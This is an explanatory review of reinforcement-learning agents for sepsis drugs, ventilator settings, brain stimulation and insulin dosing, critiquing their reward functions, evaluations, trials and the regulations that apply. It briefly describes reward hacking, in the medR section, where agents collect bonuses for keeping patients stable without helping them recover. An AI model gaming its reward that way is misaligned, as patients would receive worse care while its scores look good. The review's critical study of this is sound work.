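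The estimated benefit is hard to believe. Festor and colleagues, who include several of the developers, evaluated the original policy on hospital records and got a median value of 99.5, against 0 for the clinicians. If these values are on the same scale as the reward, at least 99.75% of patients would survive under the policy, because one death in 400 is enough to lower the average to 99.5. On that scale, the clinicians' 0 means that about half their patients died. Changing the doses of two kinds of drug can't plausibly make death from sepsis that rare.

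The narrow spread of the estimates is another reason for caution, because it could easily come from having too little data. When Festor and colleagues resampled the records 2,000 times, the middle half of the estimates were all 99.5. Importance sampling gives nearly all the weight to the few patients whose doctors happened to do what the agent recommends. If those few all lived, every resample puts most of the weight on survivors and gives nearly the same estimate.

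Sorting patients into groups by their overall measurements can also put a patient with a blood pressure of 50 in the same group as one with 65, and an agent that receives only the group must treat them alike.

Comparing the agent's choices with patients' outcomes is no more reliable. Suppose that 80% of survivors got no vasopressor in a typical hour, compared with 40% of patients who died. An agent that never recommends a vasopressor would agree with doctors twice as often for survivors as for patients who died. Its developers could report that patients did best when their treatment matched its advice, even though the agent would be dangerous. *medR* reports agreement among survivors for eight different rewards, and the vasopressor figures all lie between 77.6% and 78.6%. Such similar figures across different rewards suggest that the measure mostly reflects how often survivors got each dose.

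### Vasopressors for dying patients

Records that omit why a drug was given can make it look much better than it is. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues, 2021) adds a simple model of the circulation to try to recover some of what the records leave out. In this model, one resistance and one capacitance stand for all the arteries. A neural network estimates these two quantities, and the amount of blood the heart pumps with each beat, from the patient's history. The estimates must reproduce the recorded heart rate and blood pressure, and they still did so when the researchers corrupted up to a quarter of the data.

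Agents trained with Raghu and colleagues' reward consistently recommended vasopressors for patients close to death. Doctors had given these patients vasopressors only about 40% of the time, and even less often in the last ten hours. Nanayakkara and colleagues changed the learning algorithm, how they sampled the records and how they combined several networks' recommendations, and got similar results each time.

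They don't conclude that doctors were undertreating these patients, because families often decide, after talking to the doctor, to stop extraordinary measures, and the training data did not include those decisions. For example, suppose 100 patients have the same recorded measurements. Doctors have stopped active treatment for 60 of them, who all die. The other 40 get vasopressors, and 10 live. In the records, nobody survives without vasopressors and 25% survive with them, so the agent learns that giving them to everyone would save 25 patients. If the 60 could not have been saved, treating everyone would still save only 10.

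This is confounding, in which something the records omit affects both the treatment and the outcome. It can also work in the opposite direction, as when noradrenaline looks harmful because doctors stop it in patients who are recovering. The model of the circulation can't correct either error, because a family's decision has no effect on arterial resistance. Changing the algorithm doesn't help because every algorithm learns from the same records.

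### Checking for dangerous doses

Festor and colleagues measured how often the AI Clinician recommends something experts consider dangerous, not whether it saves lives. They defined four scenarios and counted them among 984,269 recorded decision points from a Boston hospital. Arterial pressures are averages, in mmHg. Central venous pressure, measured in a large vein near the heart, is a rough guide to whether the patient needs fluid.

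| Patient's condition | Dangerous decision | Patients' decision points | Clinicians' rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and little or no fluid | 29,089 | 54% |
| Pressure above 95 | Maximum vasopressor dose | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| Pressure 55 or below, low central venous pressure | No fluid | 661 | 54% |
| Pressure 75 or above, over 10 litres of fluid retained, high central venous pressure | Maximum fluid dose | 9,409 | 37% |

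The agent chose the dangerous option less often than the clinicians in three scenarios. In the scenario with only 661 decision points, the difference wasn't statistically significant. Overall, clinicians made 21,489 dangerous decisions and the agent recommended 20,079, about 7% fewer.

Festor and colleagues then retrained the agent, subtracting 30 points from the reward whenever a recorded decision met one of the four definitions. They chose the figure by trial and error. Since survival and death are 200 points apart, the penalty outweighs the benefit of such a decision unless it raises the chance of survival by more than 15 percentage points. The retrained agent made 18,929 dangerous recommendations, 12% fewer than the clinicians, and chose low doses of vasopressors more often.

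That still leaves many patients untreated. Clinicians made 6,859 dangerous decisions in the last three scenarios. If the retrained agent made no more than that, at least 12,070 of its dangerous recommendations came from the first scenario, which means it left at least 41% of patients with very low blood pressure without proper treatment, even though it had been losing points for this. One reason may be that patients were grouped, so a penalty for undertreating a pressure of 50 has less effect if most of the group have higher pressures.

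Some of these decisions may not have been mistakes. Clinicians were more likely to leave low pressure untreated when the patient had a low SOFA score and low lactate, so they may have tolerated it in people who were otherwise fairly well. They may also have had good reason to keep pressure high after some kinds of brain haemorrhage. Festor and colleagues tried to exclude patients whose treatment had been limited or withdrawn, but acknowledge that some remained. Those patients would raise the clinicians' error rate and distort what the agent learned.

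The 12% figure comes from the training records and covers the four scenarios that the new reward penalizes. It shows that the penalty changed the policy in the intended direction, but not that the agent avoids dangers outside those scenarios, such as giving a lot of fluid to someone with heart failure. The counts also depend on situations that the doctors' treatment produced. An agent treating patients from the start would meet other situations and might create some of them.

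Festor and colleagues' estimate of the policy's value fell from 99.5 to 90 after retraining. They expected a fall because the new reward includes penalties, and they argue that the agent became safer without losing much performance. But the original estimate of 99.5 is too implausible to support that argument.

### Rewards for ventilator settings

The rewards for ventilation agents cover a similar range, from survival alone to detailed measurements. Peine and colleagues' VentAI chooses the size of each breath, the oxygen fraction of the supplied air, and PEEP, the pressure that the ventilator keeps in the lungs between breaths. *Development and validation of a reinforcement learning algorithm* reports an estimated return of 83.3 for the agent and 51.1 for doctors. With a reward of +100 for survival, −100 for death and no discounting, they correspond to death rates of about 8% and 24%. VentAI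 recommends smaller breaths far more often than doctors did, which may be good advice, but cutting deaths by two-thirds with three ventilator settings would be extraordinary. Its records also use four-hour steps, the interval at which agents in Frost and colleagues' virtual insulin trial did worse than the doctor they learned from.

DeepVent (Kondrup and colleagues, 2022) followed a similar design. According to *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine* (Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues, 2024), it instead used conservative Q-learning, which is more cautious about rarely tried treatments, and added a step-by-step reward based on a modified APACHE II score. The original score includes points for age and chronic illness, which no ventilator setting can change. Those points cancel if the reward is the change in the score. If the reward is the score itself, they lower the reward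 by the same amount at every step, which gives the agent an incentive to end the episode early. Kondrup and colleagues evaluated the agent with fitted Q-evaluation, which in Frost and colleagues' test gave misleadingly high estimates for agents trained on averaged records.

Roggeveen and colleagues built a more detailed reward for COVID-19 patients on ventilators, using 1,118 admissions to Dutch intensive care units. Their agents choose PEEP and the oxygen fraction every hour. The intermediate reward depends on the oxygen ratio, which is higher when the lungs work better, and on dead space, the portion of each breath that takes no part in gas exchange. The final reward depends on survival, length of stay and whether the patient goes home.

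In their appendix, *Reward Function Formulation for Reinforcement Learning Model*, Roggeveen and colleagues probably use "relative change" to mean the old value minus the new one, though only their code could confirm this. The appendix doesn't define the term, and the main paper mentions only "changes between measurements". When the oxygen ratio is below 300, the agent loses 1 point for a relative change above +20% and gains 1 point for a change below −20%. If the change were new minus old, the agent would lose points when the patient's oxygenation improved. The rule for dead space would look reversed as well, since the agent would gain a point for a rise and lose one for a fall. Both rules make sense if the change is old minus new.

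Other parts of this reward could mislead an agent whichever definition is used. Each hour with a ratio above 300 earns 3 points, and the fastest discharge home earns 300, so 100 such hours in intensive care earn as much as that discharge, before discounting. Roggeveen and colleagues also trained agents with the intermediate reward multiplied by up to 8, and at the highest multiplier 12.5 such hours are enough. Death between day 7 and day 28 in intensive care loses 100 points, but death after day 28 loses 200, so the reward can favour an earlier death for a patient likely to die around day 28.

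The agent also sets the denominator of the oxygen ratio, which is the oxygen pressure in the blood divided by the oxygen fraction. If the pressure is 90 and the fraction is 0.6, the ratio is 150. If the agent then lowers the fraction to 0.4 before anyone takes another blood sample, a program that carries the old pressure forward and recalculates the ratio gets 225, although nobody yet knows how the patient has responded. Calculating the ratio only when a new sample arrives would prevent this.

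### Testing a policy under several rewards

Roggeveen and colleagues couldn't justify one exact balance between short-term and long-term goals, so they trained 69,120 models under six weights for the intermediate reward and evaluated two policies from each. One policy always took the action with the highest estimated value, and the other could change each ventilator setting by only one level at a time. Of the 138,240 policies, 17,182 did well under the reward used to train them. When the researchers evaluated those policies under the other five weights, 44% failed.

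This check is useful and requires only some extra computing. A policy that looks good only when the intermediate reward counts double has probably exploited the weighting. But all six versions contain the same rules, so a policy that exploits one of those rules could pass under every weight, and the check would be unlikely to reveal a reversed sign.

The number of policies is another reason for caution, because choosing the best 100 of 138,240 using only about 335 test admissions will favour policies that scored well by chance. Evaluating the policies under different weights reuses the same patients. Roggeveen and colleagues also looked at what the successful policies recommended. They found that one model that had passed both rounds was biased against a particular combination of medium-high PEEP and high oxygen, which its scores had not revealed. They thought this bias could disqualify the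 model from use.

### A simulator built from similar patients

A fitted simulator makes it possible to run a policy from start to finish, but its predictions need their own evidence. Chang and Kuo (2026), in *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for ICU Ventilator Settings*, built one from the records of 10,633 ventilated patients in Boston. It uses age, sex, heart rate, breathing rate, oxygen saturation and two ventilator settings, with two hours of history. To predict the next hour, the program

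1. finds the 100 recorded situations most like the patient's,
2. keeps those in which doctors chose the same ventilator settings,
3. applies the changes that followed in those cases, and
4. flags the action as anomalous if no case remains.

A clinician can look up the cases behind a prediction, which is impossible with most neural networks. The last step also improves on simulators that return an answer for any dose. However, its similarity requirement can't be very strict, because there are about 5 × 10¹³ possible observations and only 368,169 recorded examples. Even the 100 nearest cases may not be similar.

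Chang and Kuo validated the simulator using maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of the distance between two sets of data. It compares the average similarity within each set with the average similarity between them, and is zero when the underlying distributions match. Using actions that imitated the doctors', the simulator produced 20-step courses at a distance of 0.228 from real ones. Two earlier generators of artificial patient records scored 0.236 and 0.688. For single steps, the new simulator was the best of the methods tested on combinations of patient and treatment it had seen, but a neural network was slightly better on unseen combinations.

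These tests show that the simulator produces realistic patient courses under ordinary treatment, but not that it predicts the effect of changing treatment. Suppose doctors raise the oxygen supply mainly for patients who are about to get worse. A simulator that copies the records will predict that extra oxygen makes patients worse, and its patient courses will still look realistic as long as doctors choose the treatment.

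Most of the agents' apparent advantage over doctors seems to come from making more consistent choices than the simulated doctors they were compared with. Among the sickest patients, the simulated doctors met the guidelines for removing the breathing tube in 39% of cases, while seven kinds of agent did so in 92–95%. One of the seven was trained only to imitate doctors and reached 92%, so reinforcement learning seems to account for only about 3 of the 56 percentage points between the simulated doctors and the best agent. The imitating agent probably did better than the simulated doctors because it can always choose the action doctors took most often, whereas the simulated doctors' actions were drawn from the spread of recorded ones.

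Meeting the guidelines is also easier than recovering. The guidelines require adequate oxygen saturation at a low inspired oxygen fraction, and the agent sets that fraction. A simulated course ends when the patient meets the guidelines for six hours, fails to meet them for more than 120 hours, or receives an anomalous treatment. No course ends in death, and no simulated patient needs reintubation.

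Chang and Kuo also varied the reward in this simulator. The step-by-step terms mainly slowed the agents, which tended to meet the guidelines sooner without them. For the sickest patients, the average course under conservative Q-learning took 15.5 hours without these terms, compared with 16.5 under the default reward. Raising the final reward from 10 to 100 also made several agents faster, but they took more anomalous actions and met the guidelines less often.

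When Chang and Kuo trained agents on records from other American hospitals, six of the seven did almost as well in the simulator. The seventh met the guidelines for only 7% of the sickest patients, down from 94%, and anomalous actions ended 69% of its runs. The simulated doctors met the guidelines for 37% of patients, but their total reward of −19.4 was close to the agent's −19.8, so comparing rewards alone would have made the two seem about equally good.

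### A reward written by a language model

Most of these rewards depend on hand-chosen coefficients. *medR* (2026) uses a language model to write many reward functions, then selects one by comparing them with hospital records. Each function contains a potential that is high when a patient's measurements are normal and recent. The agent's reward is the discounted change in this potential minus a penalty for treatment. The potential also shrinks with time, halving every 48 hours in the paper's sepsis example, which encourages the agent to stabilize patients early.

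The treatment penalty in that example is surprisingly large. The potential never exceeds 1, so a complete recovery can add at most 1 point. The lowest dose of a single drug subtracts 0.0625 points an hour, so after about 17 hours the penalty exceeds the most that recovery could add. On this reward alone, the best policy would usually be to give very little treatment. The learning method probably prevents the most extreme undertreatment, because it restricts the agent to treatments that doctors often chose for similar patients. The example may also differ from the version used in training, since the printed code uses a quantity that it never calculates.

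The program chooses among the functions by scoring each one on recorded patients. It checks whether a high total reward goes with (1) survival and a stable SOFA, (2) recent measurements, and (3) improvement at low doses. The example reward itself includes SOFA, so part of the agreement is automatic. As printed, the formula for the first score adds the share of hours in which SOFA stays close to its admission value, so large changes in either direction lower the score. If two patients survive, one who remains at 12 therefore scores higher than one who improves from 12 to 2. The text describes this term as a check for increases in SOFA, so the formula may contain an error.

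The paper finds that an existing reward based on SOFA alone is only weakly related to mortality. This would be expected if the reward adds up changes in the score, because a patient who improves from 14 to 9 and then dies earns 5 points, while a patient who arrives with a score of 3, stays there and goes home earns none.

Naive shaping rewards, which add clinical scores to a survival reward without following the shaping theorem, did well on the survival criterion but badly on the one for improvement at low doses. *medR* interprets this as reward hacking, in which an agent collects bonuses for keeping a patient stable without helping him recover. The arithmetic of stable hours shows that this can happen. However, the low-dose criterion applies the reward to doctors' decisions, not an agent's. It also subtracts points for high doses, which favours rewards that do the same.

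The main reported gains over clinicians are 77% for sepsis, 67% for ventilation and 60% for dialysis. These percentages measure estimated return, not lives saved.

| Reward used in training | Sepsis | Ventilation | Dialysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clinicians) | −54.5 | −56.9 | −87.6 |
| Survival only | −45.3 | −31.1 | −35.0 |
| Clinical measurements only | −13.1 | −25.0 | −39.0 |
| Both combined | −17.7 | −24.3 | −35.6 |
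| medR (GPT-4 version) | −12.4 | −19.0 | −34.7 |

The estimates in this table all come from weighted importance sampling, with a separate reward written by another language model, DeepSeek-R1. This is fairer than scoring each policy with its own reward, but nobody has shown that DeepSeek-R1's reward measures what clinicians want. For ventilation, medR clearly leads. For sepsis, its confidence interval overlaps that of the SOFA-only reward, which the paper criticizes. For dialysis, it is level with the plain survival reward, and both intervals are more than 30 points wide. The dialysis agent learned from only 857 patients.

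### More records, and better ones

A larger database would make some of these estimates more precise. In Festor and colleagues' smallest scenario, doctors gave no fluid at 356 decision points and some fluid at the other 305. If about 30% of patients died and every decision point came from a different patient, the 95% margin of error on the difference in death rates would be about 7 percentage points. The real margin is wider because many decision points come from the same patients. A 3-point benefit would matter a great deal to patients but could easily go undetected. With 100 times as many records, the 7-point margin would shrink to 0.7 points.

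If the records omitted the reason for the treatment, a larger database would narrow the confidence interval around the wrong answer. In the example of the dying patients, the drug appears to save 25 in every 100 whether the database contains 100 such patients or a million. Checking the result at another hospital may not help either. VentAI's estimated return was 84.1 on a second, larger database, close to the original 83.3, but both estimates can be wrong in the same way if doctors in both places adjust the ventilator for reasons they don't record.

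Recording more of the reasons for doctors' decisions would be more useful. For example, a field for decisions to limit treatment would let researchers separate patients who went without vasopressors because they were recovering from those whose families had asked doctors to stop treatment. Recording reasons would not help researchers evaluate treatments that doctors never give, because no record contains their results.

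Records are more useful for finding faults in an agent than for proving a benefit. Festor and colleagues counted how often the agent recommended leaving a patient with a blood pressure of 50 untreated, which they could do without knowing what would have happened to the patient. Clinicians can check any list of recommendations in the same way, although they may sometimes object to a treatment that is unusual but correct.

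## Trials outside the simulator and what regulators ask for

Researchers have tested very few of these agents on patients. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 studies of offline reinforcement learning in healthcare, published from 2016 to 2026. In 45, researchers tested the agent only on past records. In two, both on insulin dosing, they ran it in a simulator. Only three included a prospective human trial, in which the agent's choices affect patients' treatment as it happens.

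Those three trials dealt with brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, insulin for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes, and a digital treatment for incontinence after prostate surgery. The incontinence trial, a pilot study that Fan and colleagues published in February 2026, used an agent trained by Q-learning. All three teams trained on local data, but 36 of the 50 studies used some version of MIMIC, the Boston hospital's records, and none of those 36 papers reported a trial. This may be because some teams that download records have no access to a hospital ward where they could run one.

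The count covers only agents that learned from stored data, so it excludes those that learned by practising on simulated patients, such as Fox and colleagues' insulin agent. At least one agent trained in simulation, Moore and colleagues' controller for the anaesthetic propofol, has been tested in human volunteers.

Between simulation and patient trials, ventilator researchers can also test the controller on a real ventilator connected to a physical artificial lung. This can expose leaks, sensor delays and valves that respond late, which a simulator may leave out. But an artificial lung has no blood to carry oxygen and no disease that gets better or worse, so the test gives little evidence about whether the controller would help a patient.

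### Brain stimulation in four patients

Surgeons can treat the tremor and slow movement of Parkinson's disease by placing electrodes deep in the brain and a pulse generator in the chest. Conventional devices stimulate at a fixed strength, which drains the battery, and too much stimulation can impair speech. In *Offline Learning of Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation Controllers for Parkinson Disease Treatment* (2023), Gao, Feng and colleagues trained agents to vary the strength and tested them on four patients at Duke University.

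Every two seconds, the agent receives the last ten readings of beta amplitude, a brain signal that tends to be higher when the disease is poorly controlled. It then picks a stimulation strength between zero and the level the patient's clinicians had already chosen. Because it can't go above that level, the main mistake it can make is to stimulate too little.

The reward at each step is

reward = −0.3 × strength − (1 if beta amplitude is at or above a threshold, otherwise 0)

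where a strength of 1 means the clinicians' level. Full stimulation therefore costs the agent 0.3 points. Ignoring later effects, it is worth using only if it lowers the chance of a high reading by more than 30 percentage points compared with no stimulation. A coefficient of 0.1 would have made the agent three times as willing to spend energy. The threshold also means that a reading just above it costs as much as one far above it.

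This reward doesn't include tremor, slowness or the patient's opinion, because Gao and colleagues scored those only once per session. The reward is a proxy, but they could check it against symptoms the agent had not trained on. Near the end of each session, the patient opened and closed a hand as fast as possible for ten seconds, then rated the treatment from 1 to 10. A watch measured how much of the session the patient spent with more than slight tremor.

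The earliest training data came from a controller that chose stimulation strengths at random, above a minimum set for the patient's safety and comfort. Such trial and error on a real person would be unacceptable with insulin, but it was presumably acceptable here because a few minutes of weak stimulation are unpleasant rather than dangerous. Patients came in monthly. Between visits, the researchers trained agents for each patient on that patient's stored sessions. At the next visit they tested two to four of these agents, with ordinary stimulation between them for comparison. Clinical experts supervised every session.

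The agents used 20% to 55% less stimulation energy than ordinary stimulation, a statistically significant reduction in all four patients. There was no significant difference in most comparisons of beta amplitude, hand speed, tremor and patient ratings. Gao and colleagues conclude that the agents worked no worse than ordinary stimulation.

That conclusion is stronger than the test allows. A test that finds no significant difference may have too little data. One patient had 97 minutes with the full-sized agent in sessions of 5 to 20 minutes, or about 5 to 19 sessions. With eight sessions for each treatment, such a test would miss a one-standard-deviation difference more than half the time. To show that the agent is no worse, researchers would decide in advance how much worse would still be acceptable, then show that the true difference is very likely smaller than that. The sessions with no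 stimulation offer some reassurance. Most of the measures changed significantly when the device was off, so they could detect the loss of treatment, though perhaps not a modest decline.

The agents controlled stimulation for a total of about 15 hours across the four patients, never for more than 20 minutes at a time. Twenty minutes is long enough to see tremor return, but not to learn how the patients would walk, speak or sleep after a week.

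The energy saving also applies only to the pulses. The agent ran on a tablet that communicated with the implant by Bluetooth, and one of the system's two batteries fell to 10% in under four hours. A neural network with layers of 400 and 300 nodes needs more than 120,000 multiplications per decision, so Gao and colleagues trained a smaller one, with layers of 20 and 10 nodes, to copy it. The smaller network needs roughly 400 multiplications and achieved similar results in patients, but Gao and colleagues say it must get faster still to run on the implant itself.

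### Predicted and actual returns

The same trial provides a rare comparison between a policy's predicted performance and its performance in a person. Gao and colleagues fitted a neural network to each patient's stored sessions to simulate that patient. They ran six policies in each simulation, estimated each policy's return, and compared the estimates with the returns recorded in the clinic.

The simulated patient generally ranked the policies better than two methods based on importance sampling, and its top-rated policy was generally closer to the true best. It estimated the size of the return at least as accurately as they did. This helps in choosing which policies to test, because a monthly visit has room for only a few.

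This comparison also covers about the easiest version of the problem, because the simulator represented one person, the policies had learned from that person's data, and each session lasted minutes. It counts as a forecast only if the sessions used to score a policy were kept out of the data used to fit the simulator. Even then, the result would be little evidence of how well a simulator could represent people whose data it was not fitted to, over months.

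The return used in this comparison included the symptoms, through the formula

bonus at the end = 10 × hand speed + 10 × patient's rating − 10 × share of time with tremor

for three of the patients. (For the fourth, whose symptoms were subtle, each 10 became 25.) If the share runs from 0 to 1, removing tremor from an entire session adds 10 points, the same as raising the patient's rating from 6 to 7. A neurologist might well want a different balance. Since the weights help decide which policy looks best, they could also change which one the patient receives at the next visit.

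### Insulin doses for 16 hospital patients

*Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes RL-DITR, an agent that recommends insulin injections for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. Doctors often adjust these patients' doses over several days. The agent trained partly on a simulated patient that was fitted to records rather than built from equations.

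The records covered 12,981 patients from two Shanghai hospitals and nearly 120,000 days of treatment. Wang and colleagues divided each day into seven periods, before and after each meal and at bedtime. They then trained the agent in two stages:

1. They fitted a patient model that takes a patient's history and the next dose, and predicts the next glucose reading and reward.
2. They trained the policy on three goals at once. It became more likely to repeat recorded doses that good rewards had followed, more likely to repeat its own doses that did well in the patient model, and less likely to differ from what the doctors had given.

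To make a recommendation, the program uses the patient model to compare plans for the next seven periods and picks the plan with the highest predicted value.

The third goal, imitation, keeps the policy close to what doctors prescribed. If the patient model wrongly predicts that 40 units would work very well for someone whose doctors gave 8, imitation pulls the policy back towards 8. It also limits how far the agent can improve on the doctors. On held-out records, the agent's doses differed from theirs by only 1.1 units on average.

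The brake matters because the patient model isn't very accurate. Its glucose predictions were off by an average of 38 mg/dL at the hospitals that supplied the training data, and by 41 mg/dL at another hospital. If it predicts 100 mg/dL, an average error could mean the patient is really at 62, which is too low.

### A reward that favours a gamble

RL-DITR's reward has a more serious fault, which a better patient model wouldn't fix. Wang and colleagues give a reward of −1 for any glucose below 70 mg/dL. From 70 upwards, they use

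reward = 1 − (risk ÷ 7.75)

and never let it fall below −1. The risk uses the constants of the Kovatchev index. (The printed formula has a misplaced bracket that would make the reward −1 at every glucose level, so the values here use Kovatchev's own version.)

| Glucose (mg/dL) | 35 | 69 | 70 | 112 | 180 | 200 | 219 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | −1 | −1 | 0 | +1 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |

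A glucose of 35, which can make a person lose consciousness, gets the same reward as 219, which is undesirable but not an emergency. Suppose a patient is at 250. A cautious dose would certainly bring him to 200, for a reward of −0.5. A larger dose has an even chance of bringing him to 112 or to 35, so its average reward is 0. An agent maximizing its expected reward at the next reading would choose the larger dose, and would do so as long as the chance of reaching 35 was below about 75%.

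The agent may never have acted on this fault in the reward. Doctors don't take such gambles, so training the agent to imitate them discourages it from gambling, and a doctor had to confirm every dose in the trial. But those protections are separate from the reward, so the fault could start to matter if a later developer gave imitation less weight to let the agent improve on doctors. Letting the penalty keep growing below 70 would remove the fault.

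### What happened in the trial

Before using the agent to treat anyone, Wang and colleagues compared its recommendations with doctors' in 40 past patients. Three specialists agreed on a reference dose for each case. The agent's dose differed from this by 1.18 units on average, compared with 1.46 for junior doctors, 1.27 for those with four to seven years of experience, and 0.95 for senior doctors. The specialists worked at Zhongshan Hospital, which had supplied some of the training records, so the agent may have come closer to their doses because it had learned local habits. In a second comparison, at a hospital that had supplied no training data, a panel preferred the agent's plan to the treating doctor's about 65% of the time.

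Wang and colleagues next put the system on the ward and asked doctors to judge 40 of its plans. When the doctors repeated the review at least two weeks later, they were willing to adopt 77.5% of the plans, more than the first time. The researchers interpret this as growing trust. More trust is welcome if the plans are good, but it may also lead doctors to check them less carefully.

The trial ran at Zhongshan Hospital from June to October 2022. The agent recommended doses for sixteen patients for up to five days. Doctors reviewed the recommendations twice a day and adopted 90.2% of them. Wang and colleagues compared the first and last 24 hours of treatment.

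| | First 24 hours | Last 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Mean glucose, finger-prick (mg/dL) | 200 | 155 |
| Time in range | 61.4% | 85.5% |
| Time above 250 mg/dL | 10.6% | 0.9% |
| Time below 70 mg/dL | 1.2% | 1.3% |

No patient had severe hypoglycaemia (a glucose reading below about 40 mg/dL, or an episode that needed another person's help) or high glucose with ketosis (a potentially dangerous build-up of acids).

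These are good results, but the trial had no comparison group. The patients were in hospital to improve their glucose and ate standard meals at regular times, so they might have improved under any competent doctor. To decide how many patients to recruit, Wang and colleagues assumed that glucose would start at 11 mmol/L (198 mg/dL) and fall by 2.5 mmol/L under clinicians' own adjustments. Under the agent, it fell by the same amount, from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L.

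A controlled trial would need many more people. If individual results have a standard deviation of 2.5 mmol/L, researchers would need roughly 130 patients in each group for a 90% chance of detecting a difference of 1 mmol/L between the agent and doctors.

The safety result has similar limits. Even if the true risk of severe hypoglycemia were 17% per patient, there would be a 5% chance that none of the 16 patients had it. The doctors also rejected about one recommendation in ten, possibly including the most dangerous, so the trial tested the agent and its supervisors together.

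Ward conditions also avoided many of the gaps between simulated and real patients. Wang and colleagues scheduled no exercise, kept other diabetes drugs unchanged and excluded patients due for surgery. Staff measured glucose at the same seven daily times that the agent had trained on, so the timing mismatch that Frost and colleagues found harmful in their simulated trial was probably small. These conditions made the agent more likely to succeed in hospital, so its success there is weaker evidence about patients at home. Wang and colleagues note that the model would need to include varied diets and physical activity for those patients.

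The reported results also don't include a comparison of the trial's glucose readings with the patient model's predictions. This comparison would have measured the sim-to-real gap directly with almost no extra effort, because the hospital system already held both the doses and the readings.

Gong and colleagues reviewed 173 studies of computer methods for timing drug doses and concluded that many of these methods also still need rigorous clinical validation.

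### What the FDA accepted in 2008

Papers on insulin agents often mention the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when they introduce the UVA/Padova simulator. *An Insulin Bolus Advisor for Type 1 Diabetes Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls it "FDA-accepted" and an ideal environment for training. Frost and colleagues call it "FDA-approved", but explain that the agency's decision lets developers use it in place of animal studies before human trials, including for the algorithms that control insulin pumps.

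An animal study helps to establish whether a device is safe enough to try in people. A good result in the UVA/Padova simulator can serve the same purpose, so a company can move to a supervised human trial without first testing its controller on dogs or pigs. The simulator result can't replace the human trial, and the decision to accept it instead of an animal study doesn't mean that a controller is safe just because it was developed in the simulator.

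A good result in a simulator is weaker evidence for an agent trained in that simulator than for a controller that engineers designed from textbook physiology, because the agent may have learned to exploit the simulator's faults.

Many researchers don't use the program that the FDA assessed. Frost and colleagues, for example, adapted an open-source version and changed the timing of decisions, which was sensible for their experiment. But a company that made similar changes couldn't rely on the FDA's decision about the original, so it would have to show that the results still held.

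### Matching the evidence to the harm

FDA guidance from November 2023 explains how companies should justify the computer models they use in applications for medical devices. It isn't legally binding, and it covers models built from physics or physiology, such as UVA/Padova, rather than standalone machine-learning models such as RL-DITR's patient model. A company first states the question it wants to answer and the model's exact role in answering it. It then judges the risk of relying on the model, based on how much the decision depends on the model and how much harm a wrong decision could do, and provides stronger evidence when the risk is higher.

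Suppose a company wants to use an insulin simulator to choose the glucose level at which its pump stops giving insulin overnight. The simulator predicts that stopping at 90 mg/dL will prevent nearly all dangerous lows.

In the first case, the company uses this prediction only to choose a setting for a hospital study in which a nurse watches each patient's glucose. If the simulator is wrong and a patient's glucose falls too low, the nurse gives the patient juice. The prediction has modest influence and the likely harm is small, so it may be enough to show that the simulator reproduces the overnight glucose of earlier patients reasonably well.

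In the second case, the company wants to skip the hospital study and send people home with the pump. A wrong prediction could lead to a seizure in someone who is asleep and alone. The company would need evidence from people like its customers whose glucose fell to dangerous levels, including on nights after exercise. UVA/Padova doesn't model exercise, and its developers checked its behaviour at low glucose in only 32 people, so it couldn't support this use even if it were adequate for the first.

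The number of real nights also matters, because no number of simulated nights can replace them. To be 95% confident that severe lows happen on fewer than one night in 1,000, the company would need about 3,000 real nights without one, which 100 people could provide in a month.

If the controller is a trained agent, the company should also check the simulator at the doses the final policy chooses. The company can identify those doses only after training, and retraining may change them.

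Separate FDA guidance from September 2023 covers physiologic closed-loop devices, which take measurements from the patient and adjust treatment automatically. It addresses topics such as faulty sensors, delays and how a device should fall back to a safe state when automatic control fails. An insulin pump controlled by an agent would be such a device, but RL-DITR was not one in its trial because a doctor confirmed each dose.

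Gao and colleagues tested their agents under an investigational device exemption, which lets researchers use an unapproved device in a study. A review board at Duke also approved the protocol, and all four patients gave written consent. Wang and colleagues' trial in Shanghai had approval from the hospital's ethics committee. Such permissions mean that reviewers found the risks of a particular study acceptable given its patients and supervision, but not that the treatment works.

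### European rules

The highest risk class in the European Union's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, includes devices that assess a patient and largely determine the treatment themselves, such as closed-loop systems. Software that only advises a doctor can fall into a lower class, depending on how much harm wrong advice could do. In either case, the manufacturer needs clinical evidence, and an outside body must assess the product before it goes on sale.

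The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, adds duties for AI in medical devices that need an outside assessment. It treats this AI as high-risk and requires risk management, suitable training data and human oversight. As of October 2026, these duties do not yet apply to medical devices.

### Where the reward fits in

The two FDA guidance documents cover how to assess whether a simulator is credible enough for its purpose and whether a device controls treatment safely. Both assessments are necessary, but neither document covers how to choose a reward, and an agent can have a bad reward even when both results are satisfactory.

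RL-DITR's reward shows how this could happen. To validate the patient model, a company would compare the model's predictions with real glucose readings. Even if the model predicted every reading perfectly, giving the agent the exact risk of a severe low from each dose, the reward would still favour the gamble at 250 mg/dL.

A clinical trial can reveal such a fault if severe lows are counted separately from the reward, as Wang and colleagues did. But a trial is a slow and risky way to find something that simple arithmetic can show. Before involving any patients, a developer could write down pairs of outcomes, such as a steady 200 against an even chance of 112 or 35, and ask clinicians which they would choose. If the reward ranks a pair the other way, someone has to change it or justify the disagreement.

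The AI Act comes closest to requiring developers to disclose the reward function. Its documentation rules require the developer of a high-risk system to state what the system is designed to optimise for, which would give an assessor a reason to ask for the reward formula and its weights. But a developer could truthfully write that RL-DITR is designed to keep glucose in the target range, and an assessor who read only that statement wouldn't learn that the agent is penalised no more for a reading of 35 than for one of 219.
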